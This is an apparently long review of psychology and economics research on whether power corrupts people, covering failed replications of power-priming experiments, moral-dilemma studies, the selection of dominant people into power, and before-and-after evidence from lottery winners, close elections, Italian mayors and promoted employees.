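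The psychologists Burgmer and Englich reported in 2012 that feeling powerful improves golf putting and dart throwing by about 0.7 standard deviations. Cusack, Vezenkova and colleagues (2015), in *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Burgmer & Englich (2012)*, ran two golf experiments and further tests online. Across 603 people they found an effect on motor skill of *d* = 0.09, with a confidence interval that included zero.

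Their first golf experiment also raised a question about whether the recall task makes people feel powerful. Independent readers gave the essays about power an average of 5.4 out of 8 for how much power the writer had, compared with 1.3 for essays about an ordinary interaction the day before. But the two groups of writers reported feeling almost equally in charge, at 3.5 and 3.3 out of 5. When Cusack and colleagues looked only at people whose feelings matched their group, the power group putted only slightly better, and chance could explain the difference. The second experiment produced a clearer difference in how powerful people felt, but still no significant difference in their putting.

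Methods other than the recall task have also produced disappointing results. In *When those who know do share*, Scholl, Landkammer and Sassenberg (2019) assigned participants the role of manager or worker, or a higher or lower position in a simulated business. Participants then had to solve a problem with other people. In the first experiment, this was a riddle about buried treasure, and each person had clues that nobody else knew. The researchers expected powerful participants to keep the important clues to themselves. Their first three experiments, with a total of 435 people, largely supported their predictions. They then ran two larger, preregistered experiments, with 323 and 547 people. Across all five, they found weak to no evidence that power made people share less.

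*Replication of Study 1 in "Differentiating Social and Personal Power"* bears more directly on approach-inhibition theory. The original experiment, by Lammers, Janka Stoker and Stapel, reported that both influence over others and freedom from others' influence make people more inclined to pursue rewards. The replication, which had 295 participants to the original's 113, did not find this effect. It did find that people with influence over others stereotyped less than people with freedom from influence, but the difference was considerably smaller than before.

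Small samples help explain why the early results looked so strong. With 42 people, a difference has to be large to reach significance. If journals mostly print significant results, the published estimates will be too high even when a real effect exists. The experiments on action and hypocrisy haven't failed a test as large as *Many Labs 3*, but they came from the same period and relied on similar samples, so they deserve less confidence than their fame suggests.

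### The defence: some people find it hard to remember having power

In *Ease of Retrieval Moderates the Effects of Power* (2017), Lammers, Dubois, Galinsky and a colleague offer a different explanation for the failures. They argue that the recall task works only when the memory comes easily. Someone who struggles to think of a time when she had power may conclude that she isn't a powerful person, and the task could then have no effect or even the opposite effect. Earlier research had found something similar with assertiveness. People who had to list twelve examples of their own assertive behaviour rated themselves as less assertive than people who had to list six.

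In three experiments, Lammers and colleagues asked people how easily the memory had come. One measured confidence, which rose on average after people recalled having power, and rose most in those who remembered easily. In another, 146 people said how quickly they would move out if their landlord wanted them to leave. In the third, 100 people said how acceptable it would be to speed to an appointment, a question taken from the hypocrisy experiments. Recalling power had no average effect on either answer. Among people who remembered easily, those who had recalled having power said they would take longer to move out and found speeding more acceptable. Among people who found remembering hard, the differences were in the opposite direction but not significant.

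This explanation doesn't vindicate the original findings. Most participants found the task fairly easy, with an average rating of 5 out of 7 or higher, so if the explanation were right, there should still have been at least some average effect on speeding and disobedience. These three experiments also measured ease only after people had answered the main question, and people who remember easily may differ from others in many ways. A fourth experiment addressed this by assigning people to recall either two memories or eight. Power again had less effect when remembering was hard, but the experiment measured confidence rather than behavior.

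Ease of recall could explain the *Many Labs 3* result only if the effect among people who remembered easily almost exactly cancelled the reverse effect among the rest. That is possible, but Ebersole and colleagues did not ask participants how easily they remembered. The explanation would be more convincing if someone preregistered it and found the predicted pattern in a sample of thousands.

### Feeling powerful and having power

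Sturm and Antonakis also object to primes because they invite demand effects. A person who has just written about being in charge may guess that the experimenter expects her to act like a boss. Galinsky and colleagues questioned their participants after the fan experiment, and nobody said they had connected the essay with the fan. But they accept that participants may have thought about how a powerful person should behave and tried to behave that way. People can do this without connecting the essay with the fan.

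Demand effects could explain why the early experiments worked, but they don't easily explain why the later ones didn't, since the later participants did the same essay task. Demand effects may depend on how obvious the expected answer is. Most people have some idea of how a boss would deal with a fan, but few could guess what an experimenter wants them to say about a friend reading a sarcastic email.

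The failed replications are better evidence about the feeling of power than about power itself. Someone who writes an essay meant to make her feel powerful has no more options than before, and nobody new depends on her. If powerful people behave badly because office brings new rewards or removes the risk of punishment, a prime should have no effect, because it changes neither. The failures therefore count against the idea that merely feeling powerful is enough to make people selfish or blind to others. They count much less against the experiments that gave leaders real money to divide, or against any effect that takes years to develop.

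### Rules or outcomes

Several studies have tested whether power makes people judge by rules or by results. This comes closer to measuring what people care about than observing what they do with a fan or a hand of blackjack. Lammers and Stapel ran the first of these studies in 2009, using moral dilemmas. In one, a doctor's patient has a fatal disease but feels well. Hospital rules require doctors to tell patients promptly, but the patient's girlfriend asks the doctor to wait until the couple return from the trip to Africa that he has always wanted. People who felt powerful were more likely to favour following the rule.

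Because Stapel was an author, replications by other researchers are the main evidence. When one team used the recall task and the same dilemma with 99 people, those who had recalled having power again favoured telling the patient at once, averaging 7.0 on a nine-point scale compared with 5.7 in the comparison group. Zheng and Guinote (2022), in *How power affects moral judgments*, asked 139 students to imagine a day as either a managing director or an employee. The directors favoured the rule more strongly, averaging 6.3 compared with 5.4 for the employees. Among 196 employees of Chinese companies and a government department, those with subordinates were less willing than the rest to let a colleague take confidential work home so that he could look after his child. This last difference could come from selection, since organisations may promote people who respect rules.

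The explanations for this pattern contradict each other. Fleischmann and colleagues, including Lammers and Galinsky, reported in 2019 that power makes people both deliberate more and attend more to rules, which can have opposite effects on their judgments. Zheng and Guinote argue that the powerful follow rules because they deliberate less. When they had students memorise numbers while reading about the doctor, those imagining themselves as employees became as strict as those imagining themselves as directors, who hardly changed. In a second experiment, telling powerful students that they would have to explain their answer made them judge more by outcomes. If Zheng and Guinote are right, part of powerful people's attachment to rules comes from quick judgment and would weaken with reflection, so a scheme for extrapolating values should not count that part as a value.

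The two sides mostly used different dilemmas. Fleischmann and colleagues used ones in which somebody dies, such as whether to push a man off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley that will otherwise kill five people. Zheng and Guinote used milder ones, including a version in which pushing one sculpture saves five others. In two later experiments that directly compared dilemmas about people with dilemmas about sculptures, power made no difference overall, but powerful participants were less willing than powerless ones to sacrifice a sculpture. The two groups gave similar answers about people.

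This result fits poorly with the claim that power leads to action. If power makes people more ready to act, it should have made them more ready to push the sculpture.

It is also hard to know what such answers measure. Gawronski and Ng (2024), in *Beyond Trolleyology*, point out that a person may refuse to push because she respects a rule, because the outcome matters little to her, or because she dislikes intervening in anything. They describe a model that separates the three by using four versions of each dilemma. The benefits of acting may be larger or smaller than the costs, and a moral norm may forbid the act or require it. *C* is the probability that the consequences decide a person's answer. If they don't, *N* is the probability that the norm decides it. If neither does, *I* is the probability that she chooses to do nothing. When a norm forbids an act whose benefits outweigh its costs,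 the probability that she approves of acting is

*C* + (1 − *C*)(1 − *N*)(1 − *I*)

If a powerful person approves more often than a powerless one in this version, she may care more about consequences (a higher *C*), care less about the norm (a lower *N*), or just prefer to act (a lower *I*). We need her answers to all four versions to tell these apart. Gawronski and Skylar Brannon applied the model to power in 2020 and found that power affected people's sensitivity to norms differently depending on whether they recalled having power or took on a powerful role. So two common ways of making people feel powerful may not produce the same state of mind.

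The *p*-values are another reason for caution. Five of the later results, counting both the main effects of power and the differences between dilemmas, have *p*-values between .028 and .046. If an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, a common target, only about one in nine of its significant results should have a *p*-value above .025, so five in a row is suspicious. Researchers may have left less successful analyses or experiments unpublished, or the effect may be real but too small for samples of this size to measure well.

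### Power, status and the published record

Zhang and Wei (2023) combined 132 samples from 95 articles on power, status and unethical behaviour. Power was associated with more unethical behaviour, and status with less. Status here means respect from others, which often comes with power but doesn't have to. A hated tax inspector, for example, has power without much status. Zhang and Wei report that both effects work partly through how people think about moral questions.

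Incentives could explain the contrast between status and power. People with status can lose others' respect by behaving badly, while people with power may be able to ignore what others think.

The estimated strength of the relationship with power depends on which studies were published. Averaging many small experiments reduces random error, but it doesn't correct for missing results. A meta-analysis of several published experiments like the one with 42 students and the sarcastic email would have found a large effect, although nearly 3,000 people later showed almost none. The opposite result for status doesn't rule out publication bias, because researchers had theoretical reasons to expect power to make conduct worse and status to make it better, and journals may have favoured results that fitted either expectation.

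The other limitation is that correlations can't show the direction of influence. A manager who bends the rules may have been promoted because she bent them, and her position also gives her more opportunities to do so. Testing statistically whether moral thinking links power to conduct doesn't solve this, because a person's moral outlook may have formed before she gained power. Without random assignment, selection and opportunity could produce the same correlations as corruption by power. Zhang and Wei's result supports the everyday observation that power and misconduct go together, but adds little about why.

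### Wealth and prison guards

Popular accounts often also cite research on social class, which doesn't measure power in the sense used here. In 2012 Paul Piff, Keltner and three colleagues published seven studies that linked higher social class with unethical behaviour. In one, drivers of expensive cars were more likely to cut off other vehicles at a Californian junction. Later studies have often found the opposite. Korndörfer, Egloff and Schmukle reported in 2015 that in large surveys from several countries, people of higher social class were more likely to give to charity and to volunteer. Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Stoop reported in 2021 that when they put misaddressed letters through doors in a Dutch city, rich households were substantially more likely than poor ones to send them on. In any case, comparing rich people with poor people doesn't show what gaining power does, because wealth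 gives people options without necessarily making anyone depend on their decisions, and many rich people grew up rich.

The Stanford prison experiment did create a difference in power. In 1971 the psychologist Philip Zimbardo randomly assigned students to be guards or prisoners in a mock jail, and he stopped the experiment after six days because some guards had become abusive. He attributed the abuse to the situation. Thibault Le Texier, who studied the archives and interviewed participants, reported in 2019 that the experimenters had given the guards rules and a daily schedule, told them how to treat the prisoners, and let them know what results they hoped for. This makes the guards' conduct look more like a demand effect, or like obedience to Zimbardo. The experiment also had no comparison group of guards without such instructions.

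### How the findings stand

| Finding | Original evidence | Present standing |
|---|---|---|
| Power makes people readier to act | Galinsky and colleagues, three experiments with 32 to 155 people | Uncertain. The first two results were barely significant, and a related test of reward-seeking with 295 people found no effect |
| Power makes people worse at taking another's perspective | 42 students for the sarcastic email, *d* = 0.77 | Failed for the email (*d* = 0.03, 2,969 people); inconclusive for the letter on the forehead |
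| Power increases hypocrisy | Lammers, Stapel and Galinsky, five experiments with 338 students | Not known to be fraudulent, but weakly supported. Power had no average effect on attitudes to speeding in a later sample of 100 |
| Power improves motor skill | Two experiments, *d* of about 0.7 | Little or no effect (*d* = 0.09, 603 people) |
| Power makes people withhold information | Scholl and colleagues' first three experiments, 435 people | Weak to no evidence after two larger experiments brought the total to 1,305 |
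| Power makes people judge by rules | Lammers and Stapel's 2009 experiments | Repeated several times in mild dilemmas, but with weak statistics and conflicting explanations |
| Power goes with unethical behaviour, and status with less of it | Zhang and Wei, 132 samples | Plausible as a correlation; its size and cause are uncertain |
| The rich behave less ethically | Seven studies by Piff and colleagues | Contradicted by large surveys and a field experiment, and not a measure of power over others |
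| Ordinary people become cruel as prison guards | One experiment without a comparison group | Unreliable, because the experimenters coached the guards |

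## Who gains power, and whether it releases what they already wanted

In most experiments so far, researchers chose at random who would have power or feel powerful. Outside the laboratory, people compete for power, and the winners may differ from the losers to begin with.

### Dominant people in powerful jobs

Dominance is the trait that best predicts who rises to power, according to *How Power Affects People* (Guinote, 2016), a review of research on power. Dominant people seek influence by being assertive and forceful. They speak and interrupt more, and their confidence makes them look competent even when they are no more competent than others. The people who choose leaders may not put honesty first. Guinote reports a survey in which three quarters of British members of parliament called decisiveness the most important attribute of a prime minister, while 32% considered honesty important.

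Kim and Guinote (2021), in *Cheating at the Top*, tested whether dominance could explain why powerful people seem dishonest. In five studies, 1,366 participants rated their own dominance through statements such as "Others know it is better to let me have my way". They also rated their own prestige, meaning how much others respected and admired them.

In Study 1, 204 students rolled a die twice in private and reported the total, which set how many raffle tickets they received. More dominant students reported higher totals (*r* = .26). Nobody could tell whether a particular student had lied, but if everyone had reported honestly, totals would not have risen with dominance.

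Study 2 tested 179 employees from various industries online. They could qualify for a well-paid second study by reporting that five virtual die throws totalled 14 or more. The researchers had fixed the total at 12, so the 63 people who reported 14 or more had lied. Kim and Guinote classed 65 of the employees as powerful because they supervised others and ranked in the middle or at the top of their organisation. The published correlation between power and lying implies that 30 of these 65 lied (46%), compared with 33 of the other 114 (29%). The powerful employees also scored somewhat higher on dominance, averaging 3.5 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.2 for the rest.

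Study 5 asked 664 members of local Facebook groups in a large European city whether they had broken Covid-19 lockdown rules in 2020. Among the 500 who had jobs, supervisors reported slightly more rule-breaking than other employees, and they were again more dominant. In both studies, powerful people also rated themselves higher in prestige, but prestige was not associated with dishonesty. An organisation that promoted people because others respected them might therefore attract fewer cheats than one that promoted the most forceful people.

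### What remains after controlling for dominance

Kim and Guinote then checked whether power still predicted dishonesty among people who were equally dominant. When they added dominance and prestige to the analysis, the *p*-value for power rose from .029 to .082 in Study 2 and from .035 to .073 in Study 5. Neither result was still statistically significant, so they concluded that powerful people may be more dishonest because dominant people are overrepresented in powerful jobs, and that power itself may have little effect on honesty.

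This is weak evidence that power has no effect. If power and lying were unrelated, chance would produce an association at least as strong as the first about 3% of the time, and one at least as strong as the second about 8% of the time. The usual 5% threshold lies between them. The coefficient for power fell by only 17% in Study 2, from .360 to .299, and by only 15% in Study 5. After the adjustment in Study 2, the odds that a powerful employee lied were about 1.8 times the odds for other employees, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.9 to 3.6. The data are therefore compatible both with power making no difference and with power more than tripling the odds.

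Some other trait that helps people rise, such as greed, could explain the part of the association that dominance doesn't, so selection could still account for all of it. But adjusting for dominance may also have hidden part of power's effect. Kim and Guinote measured dominance when people already held their jobs, and they acknowledge that having power may make people act more dominantly.

Studies 3 and 4 avoid this problem because Kim and Guinote measured dominance at least a week in advance and then assigned power at random. In Study 3, 141 students played either the manager of an art gallery or the manager's assistant. Managers chose their assistants' task and gave them an evaluation that decided how large a voucher they could win. The researchers had planned to test who would lie about solving puzzles, but a pilot suggested that students would rarely lie on university premises, so they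 measured how far students agreed with excuses for bending rules, such as that short-cuts are fine if nobody else suffers for them. Dominant students agreed more, but managers agreed slightly *less* than assistants (*p* = .052, or .038 after controlling for dominance and prestige), perhaps because the role made them feel responsible.

In Study 4, 178 British workers recalled having or lacking power, then reported how many of six puzzles they had solved. They were paid about 10 pence for each puzzle they reported solving, but only three had a solution. Recalling power made no clear difference to false claims (*p* = .40). Dominance predicted false claims (*p* = .046), but the relationship was no longer significant once the analysis included how motivated people were to do well (*p* = .088). This loss of significance does not show that the effect of dominance disappeared.

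These two studies are better evidence against a general effect of power than the surveys are, but they are limited, since one measured opinions and the other used a power prime and very small sums. And selection can't explain why the randomly chosen leaders in Bendahan and colleagues' study took more from their followers when they had more power.

### How selection adds up

A modest share of untrustworthy people can become a large share of the powerful. Suppose that 10% of people would misuse power and that they are five times as likely as others to obtain it. Among 10,000 people, 1,000 would misuse power and 9,000 would not. If 1% of the 9,000 obtain it, that makes 90 people. Then 5% of the 1,000 obtain it, which makes 50. Of the 140 people with power, 50 would misuse it, or about 36%. Bayes' theorem gives the same result in one line:

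odds among the powerful = odds in the population × relative chance of obtaining power = 1/9 × 5 = 5/9

The fivefold advantage is an assumption, and Kim and Guinote's results suggest a smaller one for ordinary supervisors. In Study 5, supervisors scored 0.39 standard deviations higher on dominance than employees without subordinates. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 19% of supervisors are as dominant as the top 10% of those employees, which is roughly twice the share. A twofold advantage for people who would misuse power would raise their share from 10% to 18%.

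But high office usually takes several promotions, and the advantage can compound. A twofold advantage at each of three stages becomes eightfold overall, and 47% of those who reach the top would then misuse their power. Kim and Guinote cite a study of the British civil service in which managers were more dominant than the general public, and senior managers more so than junior ones. Kim and Guinote expect selection to matter less where people take turns in office.

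### Whether good people should seek power

In *Does power corrupt?*, the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra points out that a good person should avoid power if it corrupts people, but compete for it if corrupt people tend to gain it. She suspects that the second pattern, selection, is more robust. Her main example is Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, who she thinks had the same ruthless outlook before and after he became a billionaire. She adds that there are few clear cases of people who sought power to improve the world, and that many of them turned out fine.

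Cotra accepts that people who want favours can distort a powerful person's judgement, and that someone may have to do harm to gain power. But her examples don't show that selection matters more than corruption. Bankman-Fried is a single case. She also names Martin Luther King and Nelson Mandela as good people who probably sought power to do good, but they are famous partly because they turned out well. Choosing such examples leaves out anyone who began with the same intentions and became a tyrant.

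A reader who commented on the essay used the argument about selection to challenge its conclusion. Nobody knows for certain whether she would misuse power. Someone might put the chance that she would at 10% and decide to seek power. But if people who would misuse power are more likely to get it, then her getting it is evidence that she is one of them. The reader suggested that the chance might then be 30% to 50%, which would require people who would misuse power to be about four to nine times as likely as others to get it. Bidders at auctions face a similar problem, because the winner is often the person who most overestimated the item's value.

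The reply gives a would-be leader good reason to trust herself less, but not necessarily to stay out. If she doesn't run, someone who came through the same selection will take the office instead. A typical candidate with a 36% chance of misusing power is no worse than a typical rival. She has reason to expect she would do better only if she has evidence that sets her apart from other winners. Feeling well-intentioned isn't enough, because many people who go on to misuse power presumably feel that way too. A record of behaving well when nobody was checking would be better evidence. The reply is stronger when nobody would otherwise have the power, as when someone builds a private army.

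### Studies in which power widened differences

Release, unlike selection, is about what power does to people once they have it. If power frees people to act on wishes they already had, its effect should depend on those wishes.

Chen, Lee-Chai and Bargh's *Relationship orientation as a moderator of the effects of social power* (2001) compared communally oriented people, who try to meet others' needs, with exchange-oriented people, who keep track of what they give and receive. The researchers brought power to mind without drawing attention to it, using words in one study and cues in the surroundings in two others. Communal participants then acted more responsibly, while exchange-oriented participants put themselves first. According to Nautilus' *Why Power Brings Out Your True Self* (2017), communal participants in one task took on more of the shared work, and exchange-oriented participants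 left more of it to a partner.

*Does power corrupt or enable?* (DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues, 2012) found a similar split in a survey of working adults and a laboratory experiment. Feeling powerful went with more selfish behavior among people with a weak moral identity, meaning that being a moral person was not central to how they saw themselves, and with less among people with a strong one. It also made people with a strong moral identity more aware of moral questions and people with a weak one less aware. That looks partly like an information effect, since a person can't take account of a moral question she hasn't noticed.

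Nautilus also describes an experiment by Eric van Dijk and David De Cremer in which Dutch students each took tokens from a pool of 400 shared with three other people. The experimenters doubled whatever remained and split it evenly, so each token a student took left her half a token better off and each of the others half a token worse off. Competitive and individualistic students took more when the experimenters named them leader than when they were followers, and they said they felt entitled to more. Being leader made no difference to cooperative students.

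Social norms discourage selfishness but mostly encourage helping, so we might expect power to release selfishness more than generosity. Joosten, van Dijke and colleagues (2015) reasoned this way in *Out of Control!?* and predicted that power would not make people with a strong moral identity help more than they already did. They had 84 Belgian students recall having or lacking power, gave some of them a task meant to wear down their self-control, and then gave everyone a chance to help someone. As they expected, the task reduced helping only among students with a weaker moral identity who had recalled having power.

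The students' average score for moral identity was 6.2 out of 7, and a student with a "weaker" moral identity, one standard deviation below average, still scored 5.6. So the study compared people who described themselves as very moral with people who described themselves as slightly less so. It also relied on the idea that self-control runs down with use, but Hagger and colleagues found almost no sign of that effect in a 2016 test across 23 laboratories.

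### Whatever happens to be on a person's mind

The traits in these studies were ones people already had. In a 2024 paper, Lamprinakos and four colleagues instead shaped participants' attitudes by asking them to list either favourable or unfavourable thoughts about cheating. Participants then recalled having or lacking power. Recalling power strengthened students' intentions to be unfaithful to a partner if they had listed favourable thoughts, and weakened those intentions if they had listed unfavourable ones. Online workers who could win up to $4 by exaggerating how many problems they had solved showed the same pattern in what they claimed.

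This suggests that power can strengthen an attitude's influence on behavior. But it undermines the popular idea that power reveals a person's true character, because participants had formed these thoughts only minutes earlier, at the experimenters' request.

Guinote's situated focus theory, which she had already proposed, predicts such results. According to the theory, power leads people to concentrate on whichever goal is most prominent, pursue it energetically and neglect the others. That goal may come from their character, their job or the situation. People's lasting traits and values come to mind often, so the powerful frequently act in character, but a new situation can make a different goal more prominent. In one of her experiments, participants described either a work day or a leisure day and then read information about work and social life. Powerful participants concentrated more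 than powerless ones on the information relevant to the day they had described. In another, hungry participants with power ate more in a tasting task than hungry participants without it.

Approach-inhibition theory connects power with seeking rewards, but Guinote thinks that most goals powerful people pursue have little to do with pleasure, and that goals tied to their jobs or characters usually come first. In her account, power changes people by altering their attention, motivation and self-control, but it does not necessarily change how important a goal is to them. A finance minister absorbed in balancing the budget may neglect the poor while caring about them as much as ever. To extrapolate the minister's values, we would have to restore the goals she had lost sight of.

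The theory's weakness is that whatever powerful people do, a researcher can usually find a goal afterwards that would explain it. The theory becomes testable when researchers specify the goal in advance, as Lamprinakos and his colleagues did by assigning people favourable or unfavourable thoughts.

### Where character made little difference

In Bendahan and colleagues' second experiment, gaining power increased antisocial choices about as much among honest leaders as among other leaders. If power amplified character, the increase should have been smaller among the honest ones. The experiment used real power and real money, so it deserves more weight than studies in which people only felt powerful.

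The results for dominance are also mixed. In three studies, Kim and Guinote found no sign that power widened the gap between more and less dominant people. In the lockdown study, the difference came close to significance (*p* = .053). Dominance was associated with rule-breaking among supervisors but not among employees who supervised nobody. Kim and Guinote suggest that dominant people may do as they like whether or not they have power. If they are right, many of the people most likely to gain power already do as they like, so gaining it would release little in them.

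Between them, these researchers have tested relationship orientation, moral identity, cooperativeness, dominance, honesty and testosterone. When researchers test this many traits, some will seem to matter by chance, especially in small samples. Power may improve some people and worsen others, and these effects may cancel out in the large replications that found no average effect. Showing this would take a similarly large sample and a trait that the researchers had named beforehand.

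Mead and colleagues came closer to measuring a change in what people want. In their experiment with bosses and participants who had equal control, they measured entitlement, which they define as a desire to be recognised as special. They used items from a narcissism questionnaire, such as "I insist on getting the respect that is due to me", and told everyone to answer based on how they felt at that moment. Among people with high testosterone, bosses scored higher on entitlement than participants with equal control (*p* = .024). Other parts of narcissism, such as a sense of superiority, showed no clear change.

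The evidence is thin, because the direct test of whether testosterone made a difference was not significant (*p* = .091). The bosses had also heard that they won the role by scoring highest on leadership tests. The other participants heard that they had the highest scores too, but gained no authority from them. People who believe they have earned a position may feel they deserve more respect, whether or not it gives them power.

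Even if the finding is right, power may have either created a wish for special treatment (value change) or brought out one that people with high testosterone already had (release). Across the two groups, testosterone on its own was unrelated to entitlement (*p* = .73), so if the wish was already there, the questionnaire didn't detect it. Mead and colleagues suggest that power and narcissism may reinforce each other. Entitled people would then seek power and become more entitled once they had it, which would combine selection with value change.

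### Telling release from value change

Most of these studies measured character with questionnaires, so they can only show that power amplifies traits people will admit to. Nautilus concludes that people who gain power shouldn't behave very differently from before. But the reformer's supporters suspect that she had a wish to rule that nobody saw until she won. A questionnaire would probably have missed it, either because she concealed it or because she didn't know about it.

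It would be better to observe people in private before and after they gain power. Suppose 10% of a group cheat when others can see them and 40% cheat when nobody can. If power only releases existing wishes by making people worry less about others' opinions, public cheating should rise towards 40% while private cheating stays the same. If power changes their values for the worse, private cheating should rise too. The private task would have to offer everyone the same reward, or new incentives could explain the rise. Researchers would also need to follow similar people who didn't gain power, in case everyone was becoming less honest.

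Two experiments resemble part of this test, but their results differ. In the hypocrisy experiments by Lammers, Stapel and Galinsky, students who had recalled having power claimed more lottery tickets after rolling dice in private. In Kim and Guinote's Study 4, recalling power made no clear difference to the puzzle results that workers reported online. Neither experiment gave anyone real power or measured the same person twice.

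Privacy also removes only some restraints. A person who would be ashamed to steal may not steal even when nobody could find out. If power dulled her shame and she began to steal in private, one observer could say that her values had changed, and another that she had always wanted the money and had lost the last thing holding her back. Who is right depends on whether her shame was one of her values or an obstacle to them. It is best to ask her, before she takes office, whether she would hate to become someone who could steal without shame. If she would, then losing her shame would change what she cares about.

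## Officials, managers and lottery winners compared before and after

The experiments with real power lasted minutes, and the surveys of supervisors covered people who had competed for their jobs. A better study would take people who all wanted the same office, assign it by chance, and measure their values beforehand and again years later. Several studies have come close, but each lacks some part of this design.

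When chance decides who gains power, as it did in the laboratory, selection can't explain why those people differ from others afterward. When chance doesn't decide, researchers can measure the same people repeatedly and compare each person with her earlier self. This controls for lasting differences between people, but someone may already have been changing when she got the job.

### Lottery winners gain options but no subjects

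Lotteries assign wealth by chance, so they can show whether a sudden gain in wealth changes a person's moral views. Wealth isn't power over others, though, so lotteries can't show what ruling over people does.

*Pocketbook Politics* (Brännlund, Cesarini and colleagues, 2024) uses a 2016 survey of Swedish lottery players. The national statistics agency surveyed people who had won large or small prizes 5 to 22 years earlier, along with matched players who had won nothing. The invitation didn't mention lotteries, and 3,362 people (69%) replied.

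Respondents answered seven questions about how far they could justify various kinds of behaviour. The questions were meant to test a theory that people who can suddenly afford things they consider immoral come to judge those things less harshly. Each $100,000 won moved the answers 0.005 standard deviations in the self-serving direction (95% confidence interval about −0.02 to 0.03), so any effect of that sum on stated moral views is tiny. The result is less certain for much larger sums, because most prizes were modest and 662 prizes above $100,000 supplied nearly all the useful variation.

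Lottery winners became more hostile to taxes on wealth, property and inheritance, by 0.044 standard deviations per $100,000 won. Their views on redistribution barely changed. Brännlund and colleagues think self-interest is the main reason. That is plausible, since someone who had won $100,000 would owe up to $803 a year if Sweden brought back its old wealth tax.

Powdthavee and Oswald found a broader shift in *Does Money Make People Right-Wing and Inegalitarian?*, which followed British lottery winners in a long-running household survey. The winners moved towards right-wing parties and became less egalitarian. Winning a few thousand pounds had nearly half as much effect on support for the right as finishing A-levels, the exams British pupils take at 18. The Swedish estimates for left-right position are in the same direction but are not statistically significant.

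These are changes in attitudes, and attitudes to taxes depend on who pays them. A winner who now opposes a wealth tax may care about herself and poorer people as much as before, in which case the change is an incentive effect. The British shift on equality is harder to interpret, because winners may have come to care less about the poor or may have objected to what redistribution would cost them.

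The Swedish winners did not become more interested in power either. The estimated effect of each $100,000 on their chance of standing for office was −0.064 percentage points, which is close to zero, and the money had no effect on whether they voted.

### Zambian politicians who barely won or lost

Very close elections are the nearest thing to a lottery for power. A candidate who wins by a dozen votes probably resembles one who loses by a dozen, since weather or a late bus could have reversed the result. Let *m* be a candidate's margin, positive if she won and negative if she lost, and let *y* be some measure of her later conduct. The estimated effect of winning is

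(average *y* for *m* just above 0) − (average *y* for *m* just below 0)

A regression discontinuity design compares candidates who narrowly won an election with candidates who narrowly lost. Both groups wanted the office and attracted about the same support, so differences in ambition shouldn't explain later differences between them. But the estimate applies to people who run in competitive elections, and may not hold for a citizen picked by lot. Defeat may also change people, so the differences may not come only from gaining office.

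In *Effect of holding office on the behavior of politicians* (2016), Enemark and colleagues recruited Zambian politicians who had narrowly won or narrowly lost an earlier election. They had them play games that measure reciprocity, the tendency to return what others do for you. In a typical game, one player receives money from another and decides how much to send back. They found that holding office made politicians more reciprocal.

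Whether this is a change for the worse depends on whose favours they return. *Effect of holding office on the behavior of politicians* points out that reciprocity supports bribery, but also legislative bargaining and help for constituents. A stronger sense of obligation could make the reformer keep her promise to the voters, or repay the party bosses who got her elected.

The games measured conduct, but they are better evidence of values than a record in office would be. Winners and losers faced the same payoffs in the game, so the ordinary rewards of office couldn't directly produce the difference between them. A sitting politician might still have an incentive to return money generously, because she expects word to get around or because building alliances has become part of her job. She might also do it out of habit, after years of trading favours. That habit would count as a value only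 if she had come to care about returning favours for its own sake.

The difference could also come from a change in the losers. If losing an election makes people less willing to repay others, winners would look more reciprocal even if holding office had not changed them. Testing the candidates before and after the vote would show which group changed.

### Italian mayors who stayed another term

*Tenure in Office and Public Procurement* (Coviello and Gagliarducci, 2017) studied how more time in office affects people who already hold power. Italian cities must hold auctions for public works such as road repairs. Firms bid by offering a percentage discount on the highest price the city will pay, and an official appointed by the mayor runs the auction. The researchers matched mayors to the auctions held in 4,171 cities between 2000 and 2005, then compared cities where the sitting mayor had narrowly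 won another term with cities where the mayor had narrowly lost to a newcomer.

An extra term for the mayor reduced the number of bidders by about 11% and the winning discount by 5.7%. It increased repeat awards to the same firm by 25.6%, and local firms won somewhat more often. The cost to taxpayers was small, about €3,426 (0.6%) on an average project of €540,000. The increase in repeat awards is more striking, and is what we would expect if mayors and contractors were becoming too close.

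A second test used a reform from March 1993, when Italy limited mayors to two terms but didn't count terms that had already begun. A mayor who first took office shortly before the reform could therefore serve one more term than a mayor who first took office shortly after it. Comparing the two groups gave similar results.

In most research on term limits, long-serving politicians are often in their last permitted term, so they may behave badly because voters can no longer punish them. Because of the reform, some second-term Italian mayors could run again and others couldn't, so Coviello and Gagliarducci could separate the effect of time already served from the effect of having no election ahead.

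The evidence goes against the more flattering explanation that experienced mayors know which firms do good work and accept higher prices for quality. Projects under longer-serving mayors finished later, and these mayors also paid more for standardised goods and services, whose quality varies less.

The outcomes measured are all conduct, and they are worse under long-serving mayors. But Coviello and Gagliarducci explain this without assuming any change in the mayors' values, because collusion requires trust that takes time to build. A mayor willing to make a corrupt deal on her first day may have had nobody to make it with. Moving long-serving mayors to cities where they knew no contractors would help to distinguish this explanation from a change in values. A transferred mayor should start again with clean auctions if the damage came from relationships, but she should look for partners sooner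 than a new mayor would if she had come to care less about the public.

### Swedish politicians who didn't get rich

Studies of politicians' incomes are more reassuring. Berg (2020), in *On the Returns to Holding Political Office*, used records of all Swedish politicians who ran for office between 1991 and 2006. She compared local candidates who narrowly won a seat with candidates from the same party who narrowly missed one, and found that winning brought no financial gain in the short or long run.

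According to *Politicians' Payments in a Proportional Party System*, members of the national parliament did gain financially, mostly through their official pay while in office. Afterwards they received more pension income and worked less, but this was a change in the source of their income.

Income records can't show what the politicians cared about, and they would miss cash bribes. But they are evidence against the idea that people who reach office routinely use it to make a fortune. Sweden has strong checks on its officials, so the result may reflect Swedish institutions more than human nature. An ordinary councillor also has much less power than an Italian mayor, because a councillor has one vote among many while a mayor chooses who runs the auctions.

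### Employees before and after promotion

Employers don't promote people at random, so studies of managers rely on repeated measurements. *Longitudinal Bidirectional Associations between Personality and Becoming a Leader* (Asselmann, Holst and Specht, 2022) used a German survey that questions the same people every year. It compared 2,683 people who became leaders with 33,663 who didn't. The study covered the five years before and after the promotion, according to *First risk-prone, then self-confident*, an article from Adlershof, the Berlin science park where Asselmann worked.

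Before they led anyone, future leaders were more extraverted, open, emotionally stable and conscientious than other people, and they took more risks and trusted others more. As promotion approached, they became still more extraverted, open and willing to take risks. Much of what looks like an effect of leadership therefore comes from selection, or from changes that happen before promotion.

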